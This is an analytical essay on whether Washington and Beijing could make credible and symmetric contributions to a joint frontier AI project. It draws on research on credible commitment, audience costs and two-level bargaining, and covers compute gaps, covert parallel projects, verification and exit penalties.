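Suppose Xi has put DeepSeek into a joint project and the Americans have accepted it. The officials who ordered the lab in could order it out next month, or leave it in place and move its best researchers elsewhere. They could also run a hidden parallel project, continuing frontier development in secret after claiming to have pooled China's labs. American negotiators would know all this before they signed, so Beijing's promise would be hard to rely on because of the same freedom that let it promise the lab so easily.

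Beijing would need to make a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would hurt the one who made it. It couldn't take back weights that the Americans had already copied, but it would have to keep supplying researchers, chips and new models. If Washington doubted this would continue, it would presumably keep a lab of its own in reserve, which would give Beijing a good reason to do the same. The contribution could therefore fail because others doubted it would last, even if Beijing sincerely meant to continue it.

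### Lending to a king

In the classic study of this problem, *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), North and Weingast ask why lenders trusted the English government so much more after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament limited the Crown's powers. The earlier Stuart kings could change the terms of their debts as they liked. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. A year later he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money.

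North and Weingast argue that a ruler can make his promises believable either by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting rules that he can't change alone. Reputation works while he expects to need the same lenders again. It tends to fail in a war that threatens his survival, because he then needs money immediately more than he needs any future loan. It can also fail when he finds another source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

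After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Over the same decade the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent to between 6 and 8 per cent, and by the 1730s it was 3 per cent. Lenders supplied far more money for a smaller return, which is hard to explain unless they thought the risk had fallen.

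Later historians have questioned how much of this the new constitution achieved. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that Britain's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after the revolution. David Stasavage argues that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party closest to them, were in power. If he is right, a veto protects a promise only when its holder wants the promise kept. It is hard to name anyone in Beijing who would lose if a joint project ended and who could also veto the decision to end it. Congress has the power to forbid a lot, but many of its members would welcome the end of a project with China.

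The two situations in which concern for reputation failed to restrain English kings could both arise with AI. Beijing and Washington might each stay in a joint lab for years to protect their reputations. That motive would be weakest if one of them believed a decisive advance was close, or if China no longer needed American chips.

### Leaders who pay for backing down

Political scientists have looked for a similar restraint in foreign policy. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down faces a political penalty at home, called an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A leader who escalates despite the risk of a large penalty is therefore probably serious.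 In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Many scholars concluded that democracies make more believable threats because voters can remove their leaders.

In 2008 Jessica Weeks objected that voters aren't the only people who can do this. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after the plotters had made sure of the KGB, which he didn't control. On her account an autocrat faces real audience costs under three conditions:

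- Senior colleagues can plan against him before his security services catch them.
- They can expect to keep their own positions after he falls.
- Foreigners can see that all this is possible.

Weeks tested the idea on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She measured how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action, assuming that targets resist less when they believe the other side. She controlled for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. Targets resisted democracies and one-party states about 27 per cent of the time, and personal dictatorships, where the leader controls appointments and the security services, about 48 per cent of the time.

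This research has serious critics. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any evidence that leaders suffered politically for inconsistency as such. Leaders usually kept their threats vague, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether it matched earlier statements. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in 2012 that the standard data on military disputes, which Weeks also used, contain few real threats of any kind. Using data on explicit threats, they found that democracies' threats worked no better than those of other states.

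Democracies may also look credible because of the kinds of disputes they get into. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, the kind most likely to end in war, so their leaders can choose more carefully where to take a stand. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* notes another weakness, that researchers had no way to measure audience costs except by regime type, which makes it difficult to test whether audience costs are related to regime type.

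A further problem is that all these studies are about threats. Fear of punishment at home may stop a leader from retreating in a confrontation, but a joint project would require him to keep cooperating with a rival. An American president who walked out of a lab shared with China might well gain votes. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. By the same logic, a public that never liked the joint project would probably forgive a leader for leaving it.

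### Who could hold Xi to his word?

Weeks's conditions fitted China better a generation ago. Party elders around Deng Xiaoping forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, and much of the leadership stayed in place. Xi has since taken control of most of what a plotter would need to remove him. Since 2018, the armed police have answered only to the party's central leadership and the military commission he chairs. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency the same year. In 2022 he filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general on the commission, whom many observers had considered one of Xi's closest supporters.

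Weeks counted one-party states with a dominant personal ruler as personal dictatorships, so by her method China today probably belongs in the less credible group. Xi's colleagues may restrain him more than outsiders know, but hidden restraint wouldn't make his promises more believable, because her theory requires that foreigners can see it.

Ordinary citizens might restrain him instead. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argues that Beijing can show resolve by letting nationalists protest against a foreign country. Crowds are dangerous to an authoritarian government and hard to suppress once they have formed, so allowing them makes it harder for Beijing to back down. She compares two crises with the United States. The authorities allowed large protests in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented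 protests in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss finds that this difference affected how firm American officials thought China was.

However, Chinese citizens don't seem to judge their government very strictly. In two survey experiments that Weiss describes in *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea*, Chinese internet users approved of tough talk even when tough action didn't follow. A 2019 study by Weiss and Allan Dafoe, summarised by PoliSciData, found that citizens did disapprove when the government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but their approval rose when officials presented restraint now as a way to succeed later. Xi could probably defend leaving a joint project in a similar way, as a necessary step towards self-reliance.

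Nationalist protest is therefore better at making a threat believable than at making cooperation believable, though it might help a little with cooperation too. If crowds in Beijing demanded that China leave the joint lab and the police sent them home, Washington would learn that Xi was willing to risk some anger to stay in.

Washington could also judge Beijing's intentions partly by what it paid at the start. If Beijing paid DeepSeek's shareholders the full $92 billion or so and accepted that other investors would be alarmed, it would presumably want the project to succeed. Washington could infer much less from an order that cost Beijing almost nothing. But the $92 billion would be gone whether Beijing stayed or left, so it wouldn't make leaving more expensive later.

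### A promise and an alarm

Research on trade is closer to the subject, because a trade agreement is a promise to cooperate. In *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2002) argue that when imports become expensive, voters can't tell whether world prices have risen or their own government has quietly raised trade barriers to reward its friends. They may therefore dismiss a leader who has done nothing wrong. He can protect himself by signing a trade agreement, because foreign governments will complain publicly if he breaks it. Mansfield and his co-authors call such an agreement both "a promise and an alarm". An autocrat has less to fear from voters and so gains less from signing.

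They tested this on pairs of countries from 1951 to 1992, allowing for trade flows, economic size, alliances, distance and other influences. Democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form a preferential trade agreement, and two democracies were roughly four times as likely as two autocracies. Because the test covered only the signing of agreements, it is little evidence of who keeps them. The theory also assumes that voters want lower trade barriers than their leader does. If American voters were more hostile to a joint lab than their president was, the theory would give no reason to expect one.

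Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, found a similar weakness in an earlier paper by the same three scholars. They had concluded that two democracies would agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would. Dai showed that the result depends on what the decision makers want, so knowing the type of regime isn't enough to predict it.

For a joint AI project, the more useful half of their idea is the alarm that alerts others when a promise is broken. Exporters notice a new tariff as soon as their goods reach the border, but a foreign lab can't notice a training run in a building it doesn't know about. People in China who could notice one would take a grave risk by reporting it. American employees can go to a journalist or a member of Congress, though they may lose their jobs and, if the work is secret, face prosecution. Without an alarm, an agreement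 depends much more on the good faith of whoever made the promise.

### The hidden parallel project

The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons for nearly two decades after signing the convention that banned them. It signed in 1972, and the convention had no provision for routine inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on the weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

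Biopreparat survived partly because legitimate vaccine research looked much the same from outside. Commercial computing could give AI training similar cover. A training run at Forethought's proposed limit of 10^27 operations would occupy about 80,000 H200 chips for a year, assuming each chip managed 40 per cent of its rated speed. A cloud company serving hundreds of millions of people could plausibly have a facility that large, and it would be difficult to tell from outside whether the chips were handling customers' requests or training a new model.

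A hidden AI lab could also manage with much less than this. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, a secret team could start from the joint lab's latest model and improve it. The team would begin level with the joint lab and keep its own discoveries secret, so neither government could be sure that the joint lab was still ahead.

Beijing could hold back people without a secret building by sending DeepSeek's well-known researchers to the joint lab and keeping the most promising younger ones. The Americans could check whether the 18 core contributors to the R1 model had arrived, but they would have no list of the people likely to matter next. The leadership also can't credibly promise to stop companies from doing this, because a company could do it without Beijing's knowledge.

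Democracies have kept large secrets too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden revealed the full programme in 2013. An American government might be able to hide a frontier lab for a while, but it would need staff from companies whose employees have repeatedly objected in public, and it would have to keep the secret through changes of president. Beijing seems better able to hide a project, but by less than a simple contrast between open and closed societies would suggest.

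### The case for a long-serving leader

Chinese negotiators could reply that elected governments are the ones that leave international agreements. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, as each new president reversed the last one's decision. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Xi has led his party since 2012, and the American presidency has changed hands three times since then. China stayed in the Paris agreement throughout, and it has delivered its parts for the ITER fusion reactor.

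A leader who expects to stay in office also has a reason to protect his reputation, because he will still be in office if others stop trusting him. A president in a second term will leave office within four years. North and Weingast's first way of making a promise believable may therefore work better for Xi than for an American president, as long as neither thinks the survival of his state is at stake.

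Studies of military alliances differ on whether democracies or autocracies are more reliable partners. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies are less reliable allies when war comes, because shifting majorities undo earlier commitments. But Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues found in 2009 that non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance when a new leader relied on different supporters, and that such changes had much less effect in democracies. Both could be right if an autocracy tends to be steady until its leader changes. Xi is 73 and has named no successor, which matters much more for a project meant to last 20 years than for one meant to last three.

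Between 1980 and 2003, democracies in the world trade system were more likely to break its rules if they elected legislators from single-member districts, as the United States and Britain do, than if they used proportional representation. Legislators from single-member districts depend more on narrow local interests, which trade rules often hurt. A US contribution might therefore be less secure than the general research on democracies implies.

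But a leader who stays in power can still change policy. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. By 2018, according to American officials, China had put missiles on three of its outposts there. Beijing's rules on Nvidia chips also changed direction within months.

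An American exit would at least be easy to see. Washington announced both its departures from the Paris agreement in advance, and the agreement requires a year's notice. A president could also ruin a joint lab without leaving it by cutting its funding, but the cuts would probably be visible because the federal budget is largely public. Beijing, by contrast, could formally stay in the project for years after moving the important work elsewhere.

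### Putting numbers on it

An invented example makes it easier to see what these arguments are about. Suppose a democracy and a party-state have each promised a lab. The expected contribution after t years is the chance that the government delivers the lab at all, times the share of the lab's abilities that arrives, times the yearly chance of survival multiplied by itself t times:

expected contribution = chance of delivery × share delivered × (yearly survival)^t

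In this hypothetical example, the democracy has a 0.5 chance of delivering its lab, because Congress, the courts or the owners may stop it. If it succeeds, 0.9 of the lab's abilities arrive, since most of the staff have agreed to come, and the contribution has a 0.9 chance of surviving each year. The party-state has a 0.9 chance of delivering its lab, but only 0.6 of the lab's abilities arrive, because some researchers hold back, and the contribution has a 0.8 chance of surviving each year. The last two columns show the results with the two survival rates swapped.

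| Years elapsed | Democracy | Party-state | Democracy, rates swapped | Party-state, rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With the original numbers, the party-state leads at first, falls behind after about a year and a half, and is clearly behind after three years. Measured by the total contributed since the start, it stays ahead for nearly three and a half years. With the survival rates swapped, the party-state leads throughout.

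People who disagree about whether Beijing could contribute its labs more easily mostly disagree about these inputs. They might give the United States a low survival rate because of the Paris agreement, or China a low one because of the Spratly Islands. Research on regimes and promises doesn't settle which country's rate should be higher, because it mostly measures threats and the signing of agreements, and its findings on alliances conflict.

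The share delivered matters just as much. If it were 0.5 for the party-state instead of 0.6, both would start at 0.45, and at the original survival rates the party-state would trail from then on. Expecting modestly less effort from reluctant researchers is therefore enough to remove Beijing's initial lead.

The formula overstates the contribution of a government that cheats, because it treats the missing 0.4 of the party-state's lab as idle. If those researchers are in a hidden parallel project, they are building on the joint lab's models and competing with it, and the true contribution could be negative.

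## What the difference means for negotiating symmetric contributions

Xi's freedom to decide can weaken China's bargaining position. If a Chinese negotiator said his government could never accept the American terms, the Americans would doubt him, because Xi could accept them immediately. An American negotiator could make the same claim more credibly by pointing to the Senate, so the institutions that make it difficult for Washington to contribute a lab can also help it get better terms.

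Schelling (1956) makes this argument in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In most negotiations, both sides would prefer any of a range of outcomes to no deal. A side that can prove it cannot retreat gets an outcome near the end of the range it prefers. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but who has made an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can take $16,000 or keep the house. American diplomats are in a position similar to the buyer's when Congress has fixed their terms by law and won't meet in time to change them.

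Putnam (1988) describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which leaders must satisfy the foreign government and their own constituents at once. A country's "win-set," in his terms, is the set of agreements its constituents would approve. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, and the side with the smaller win-set tends to get more of the gains.

Suppose the two governments are negotiating over China's share of control in a joint lab. Beijing won't accept less than 25 per cent, and the US president would concede up to 50. Both would accept any share in that range, and two equally skilled teams might settle in the middle, at 37.5. But if the Senate won't approve more than 35, the range shrinks to 25–35 and the middle falls to 30, which is 7.5 percentage points better for the president. If the Senate would approve only 20, there would be no deal, even though the president and Xi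 both wanted one.

Presidents have used this argument before. During the Panama Canal negotiations, Putnam notes, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The constraint was real, since the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties in 1978 with 68 votes, one more than required.

A difficult Senate also makes American promises worth less. Putnam distinguishes cheating from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator means to keep a promise but can't get it approved at home. If Beijing thought the Senate had only an even chance of approving the deal, it would count the American contribution at about half its value and ask for something extra in return. It might also exaggerate its doubts to get more.

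The advantage of tied hands is easy to overstate. Putnam calls the two-level game a metaphor, not yet a theory. In the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which he co-edited, leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and the tactic seldom worked.

### Limits that Beijing could point to

Putnam expects diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship to have more trouble than those from a democracy in claiming that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. But approval at home need not involve a vote. Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and trade unions can defeat a government's agreement with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate.

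AI researchers have a similar kind of power. Chinese negotiators could say that Beijing can order DeepSeek's staff to join, but that the researchers will do good work only if China has equal standing in the lab. This may well be true, and it is easier to believe than a claim that the legislature would rebel. But by using this argument to support their demand for equal standing, the negotiators would weaken their own offer, because they would give the Americans reason to think the Chinese contribution might be worth little.

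Xi could instead publicly commit to a principle. Schelling observes that a negotiator can defend a principle more convincingly than an arbitrary number, because giving way would discredit the principle everywhere else. Beijing has already told other countries that all states have equal rights in AI. It could say that accepting less than half the votes would contradict this, though in the example 50 per cent is well above what the Senate would approve. Americans might also doubt that accepting less would hurt Xi much at home, since he controls the news.

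Beijing's best protection is probably that it can do without a deal. A country that loses less if talks fail has to concede less, whoever makes its decisions. If Xi thinks Chinese labs can stay within a few months of American ones, he can hold out for a large share of control without help from a legislature.

### Equal by which measure?

Both governments would want to tell their publics that the contributions were equal. Schelling mentions that a negotiator can weaken an opponent's commitment by showing that "proportionate contributions" has several meanings. Suppose country A has 500 units of computing power and country B has 100. Each of the following rules treats them equally in some sense.

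| Rule | A gives | B gives | A keeps | B keeps | Joint lab has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts (50 each) | 50 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal shares (half each) | 250 | 50 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Equal remainders (20 each) | 480 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 560 |

B gives 50 units under both of the first two rules, but A gives five times as much under the second as under the first. Equal remainders would require A to give up nearly everything. The stronger country will therefore tend to argue for equal amounts and the weaker one for equal remainders, and each can honestly call its proposal symmetric.

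The effect of the contributions also depends on how the countries share the joint lab's computing power. If they split it equally, contributing equal amounts changes nothing, because A can still use 500 units in total and B 100. If each contributes the same share of its computing power, here half, A can use 400 and B 200. If each keeps the same amount for itself, both can use 300. The equal split of inference compute in Goldstein and Salib's OpenSeek plan could therefore have very different effects depending on how much the governments agree to contribute.

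Forethought's ban on frontier training outside the project is a kind of equal-remainder rule, because each country can keep its chips but is left with zero frontier training of its own. This would be easier for Washington to accept than shipping away 480 of 500 units, but harder to check.

Vague wording about what makes contributions symmetric might help both governments sign. The US president could tell the Senate that each country had given an equal amount, while Xi could tell the party that China had equal standing. But inspectors can't check a contribution without a formula for measuring it, so the two sides would have to agree on one before the first transfer.

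### The gap in computing power

The gap is wider than five to one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the United States has 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 and China has about 10 per cent, including chips made in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. The estimates probably differ partly because some count chips by location and others by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies.

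These estimates usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's. This is much better than counting chips. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of their computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data.

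But two clusters with the same rating can differ a great deal in practice, because the unit leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. If Beijing contributed 50 units of Huawei chips and Washington 50 units of Nvidia chips, the joint lab's engineers would prefer the Nvidia chips.

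Smuggling makes it harder to agree on how much computing power China starts with. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The owners won't want to declare these chips, and Beijing may not have a full list of them.

Suppose B declares only 67 of its 100 units. Under equal amounts it still has to deliver 50, so hiding the rest doesn't reduce what it gives. Under equal shares it delivers 33.5 and keeps 66.5 instead of 50. Under equal remainders it delivers 47 and keeps 53, while A has only 20 left. Concealment therefore does the most damage under equal remainders, the rule meant to produce the most equal result. An agreement based on shares or remainders would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips, which Washington would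 hate.

The date of the count also matters, because Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If A's stock grew at that rate, the 450 units it kept when both sides contributed equal amounts would become 1,125 within a year, and its 50 units in the joint lab would hardly matter. A lasting agreement would have to set contributions as a share of each year's new chips. Even then the balance would shift, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

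### The gap in models and people

The gap in capability looks much smaller. According to 80,000 Hours, the best Chinese models now do about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American labs have made their models harder to copy. It also reports the latest scores on a broad index of tests: 65 for the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

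A negotiator who wanted a smaller number could cite The News International's *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*, which puts the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. This appears to be the 39-point rating lead in Stanford's AI Index, converted to a percentage. The percentage means little because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. "Months behind" is easier to interpret, but it depends on the tests, and either government could try to change it before the valuation date. Washington could tighten its export rules, and a Chinese lab could hold back its best model.

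Rules based on what each side keeps don't work for model weights, because a country that shares a copy keeps the original. If both sides handed over their best weights, China would gain about half a year of progress and the United States very little, since many of the Chinese weights are already public. Washington would presumably ask for something else in return, and China could offer electricity. Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't use it for AI without advanced chips. A joint project could combine China's electricity with those chips, but only if Washington let the chips go to China.

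Staff are even harder to count. At the end of 2025, according to Qian, DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. If each company sent 100 people, DeepSeek would give up a share of its staff twenty times as large. If the governments valued staff by salary, one American would count as about eight Chinese researchers, which Beijing would find insulting and which would be a poor measure of skill. Both governments might also want to count the same person, since researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

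However, the pay gap might help Beijing find volunteers more easily than Washington would. The joint lab would have to pay people equally for the same job, and even half an American salary would be about four times what a typical Chinese researcher earns now.

Know-how has no agreed unit of measurement. The value of a training method depends on what the other side already knows, and the owner can't fully demonstrate the method without giving it away.

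### A price list from ITER, votes from Intelsat

The members of ITER, the fusion project, had to compare magnets from one country with power supplies from another. They assigned each package of work a value in advance, in a special unit worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices. A member earns the agreed credit as it completes the work, whatever it spends, so it gets no extra credit for using an expensive or wasteful manufacturer. The members also don't have to argue about exchange rates or wages every year.

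A joint AI lab could do the same with computing power. The governments could agree on a value for an hour on a cluster of a given size that runs a standard training job at a given speed, and give no credit for hours when the cluster is down. This would account for the difference between Nvidia and Huawei chips better than H100-equivalents do. The method depends on engineers being able to test a cluster, as they can test a magnet, so it would work much less well for a research team.

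Dividing work fairly can also make it harder, as it did at ITER. Six of its seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, partly because each wanted to learn how. In a joint AI lab, both governments would want their own people on every important team, even where one country's engineers could do the job alone.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model, tied votes to investment. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the American company Comsat held about 61 per cent and could not fall below half as new members joined. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites, with regular adjustments, and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board. China joined in 1977. The American share fell to roughly a quarter in the 1980s as other countries used the system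 more.

Intelsat let its members contribute unequally. A country that used the system more paid more and had more votes, up to a limit. That suits a commercial service, but in a joint AI lab, votes based on use would favour the country with the most customers and chips, which is currently the United States.

Forethought gives Washington 52 per cent of the equity and the votes, and leaves 23 per cent for all later members to buy. Even if China bought all of it, it would probably have less than the 25 per cent it demanded in the example. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. China wouldn't be a founder and couldn't block them alone. Beijing might accept this temporarily if votes were later allocated by use, as they were at Intelsat, and it expected Chinese use to grow.

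### Approval first, then small steps

The main danger on the American side is that the contribution never arrives, and on the Chinese side that it is incomplete or doesn't last. The same contract can deal with both, but some clauses will matter more for one side than the other.

Requiring domestic approval before the first transfer would mainly protect against the United States failing to deliver. Congress would pass the necessary law and approve several years of funding before either side handed over anything. In the 1960s, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The Trade Act of 1974 then guaranteed future trade agreements a yes-or-no vote without amendments. A similar guarantee would stop Congress from rewriting the deal, but Congress could still reject it.

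The Americans would learn little from a vote by China's legislature. They could ask instead for steps that require some sacrifice and that outsiders can see, such as paying a lab's shareholders, issuing its export licences or completing a shareholder vote in Hong Kong. These steps would take months, so Beijing would lose part of its advantage in speed. Approval now also can't show what the next Congress, or Xi himself, will want in three years.

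Staged transfers limit the damage if either side cheats. Schelling gives the example of two people who each promise the Red Cross a million dollars if the other pays too. Each is tempted to let the other go first and then keep his own money. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. In the equal-shares example, A could give its 250 units in ten instalments of 25 while B gave its 50 in instalments of 5. If B stopped after receiving an instalment, A would have lost at most 25 units more than it had agreed to risk.

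Governments don't always need this. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan promised economic stimulus, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. Putnam reports that Germany and Japan enacted their part more than six months before Carter acted on his. Carter still kept his word, but the three countries were allies who expected to need one another again.

Staging works best for contributions that a country can take back, such as hours on a cluster, and badly for a new training method, which nobody can unlearn. The governments should therefore begin with computing time, then send staff, and share unreleased weights and methods last. They still cannot tell from any schedule whether a partner is making the small early contributions only to reach the stage where the valuable ones are shared.

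### Checking the people and the chips

Retention tests would address the worry about China's researchers. The lab could list the people each side had promised, including junior researchers the other side had chosen after interviews, and check after one and two years how many still worked there. Part of each country's credit would depend on the result. Schelling points out that when nobody can observe what a bargain is about, the parties have to tie it to something they can observe, as an employer does by paying a salesman for sales instead of effort.

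But Beijing could pass a retention test by refusing to let people leave. The test would be more informative if every researcher had a regular, protected chance to return to their old job, and if it counted only those who had been free to go. The test should also allow replacements of similar quality, because American staff may resign for ordinary reasons.

A handover exercise would test whether each side had shared enough to reproduce its work, not just whether its engineers had shown up. American engineers could try to repeat one of DeepSeek's recent training runs on a small scale, using only the files and advice they had received, while DeepSeek's engineers did the same with an American model. If the result was much worse than the original, something was missing. The exercise would reveal missing code and poor explanations, but not an idea that a researcher had never used at home and chose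 not to mention.

Inspectors would also have to check how much computing power each country kept. They could count chips at declared sites, compare electricity use with the declared number of chips and look for unexplained purchases. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a useful precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft beforehand to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. Chinese technicians could likewise examine an American monitoring device before anyone installed it in a Chinese data centre, and American technicians could do the same with a Chinese device. The United States left the treaty in 2020, however, and Russia left in 2021.

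Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A large conventional training run produces heavy traffic between thousands of chips, which inspectors might look for. But training increasingly happens after that run, often by having the model attempt tasks and learn from its scores, and this work can look much like serving customers. Qian cites an estimate that this later training will take up 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024.

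Inspectors would also miss chips at undeclared sites and chips that a Chinese company rents abroad. The smuggled stock alone may be large enough for a serious hidden project. Epoch AI's middle estimate of that stock is about eight times the roughly 80,000 chips needed for a one-year training run at Forethought's limit. Some may be broken or scattered, but even the low estimate would be enough for three such runs at once.

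Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods may be one of the safer subjects for rivals to research together. The two governments could start this work well before they agreed to pool anything, and it would give them better inspection tools if they later did. They would still have to guard against a partner hiding a back door in jointly developed equipment.

### Making it costly to leave

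Exit penalties would address the risk that a country reverses its commitment. A country that leaves ITER still owes its share of construction costs. A joint lab could go further by holding several years of each country's contributions in an account in a third country, and paying part of a country's deposit to the other side if that country left. The same penalty should apply when a government misses its contributions without formally leaving, since Congress is as likely to withhold the lab's funding as to end the lab.

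Even a $50 billion deposit would hardly deter a government that thought it was about to win the race. Losing the newest model might matter more. Forethought suggests giving the leaders of all founding countries switches that can shut down the project's data centres. It also suggests encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that no one could use the complete model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

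With only two members, each would have a veto and could paralyse the lab. A neutral third country could hold a deciding part, if the two could agree on one. Even then, someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building where this happens has a chance to copy them. None of these arrangements can take back what departing staff have learned, or detect a government that stays in the lab but sends its best new ideas elsewhere.

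### Whole labs or new staff and machines

Merging existing labs may bring a joint project few chips, even though it sounds like the larger contribution. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Those cloud contracts might end if the labs were transferred to a project shared with China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the top labs. A country could therefore give up all its famous labs and still have the hardware to start new ones.

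A merger brings teams that already work well together, along with their code, data and records of failed experiments. It also brings the owners' claims and the staff's resentment, and someone has to judge what each company is worth. If the project failed, the governments might not be able to restore the original labs.

Contributions would be much easier to make symmetric if each government instead bought or reserved new computing power and recruited volunteers. Each side could provide the same number of hours on tested clusters and 200 researchers approved by the other side, without declaring everything it had at home. Smuggled chips wouldn't affect the calculation, and reluctant owners would have little to object to. Congress would still have to fund the US contribution, but no court would have to decide whether the president could take a company. Beijing's power to command would also matter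 much less, because both governments would mostly be hiring people and buying equipment.

The weakness of such a lab is its size. If the two countries gave equal amounts of computing power, the joint lab would have more than A kept only if each gave more than a third of A's original total. B can't give more than it has, so this is impossible unless A has less than three times as much as B. The plan fails at a ratio of five to one, and by a wide margin at the real ratio of seven to one or more. If each country instead gave the same percentage of its computing power, each would have to give about 45 per cent at five to one, and nearly 47 per cent at seven to one, for the joint lab to have more than A kept.

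OpenSeek would only need to beat the best of the other American labs, though, not all of them combined. If the largest remaining American lab used a fifth of what A kept, contributions of about 46 units each would be enough at five to one, and about 64 at seven to one. At 16 to one, B would have to give more than it has. A lab built from equal contributions might therefore just reach the frontier if the gap is near the low end of the estimates and China gives up most of its chips, which Xi seems very unlikely to accept.

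Washington could make up the difference by contributing more than Beijing, but it would then have to defend an unequal bargain in the Senate. A smaller project on verification or safety testing wouldn't need a world-leading joint lab, so equal contributions of new staff and computing power would be enough. Both countries' own labs would keep racing each other during the project.
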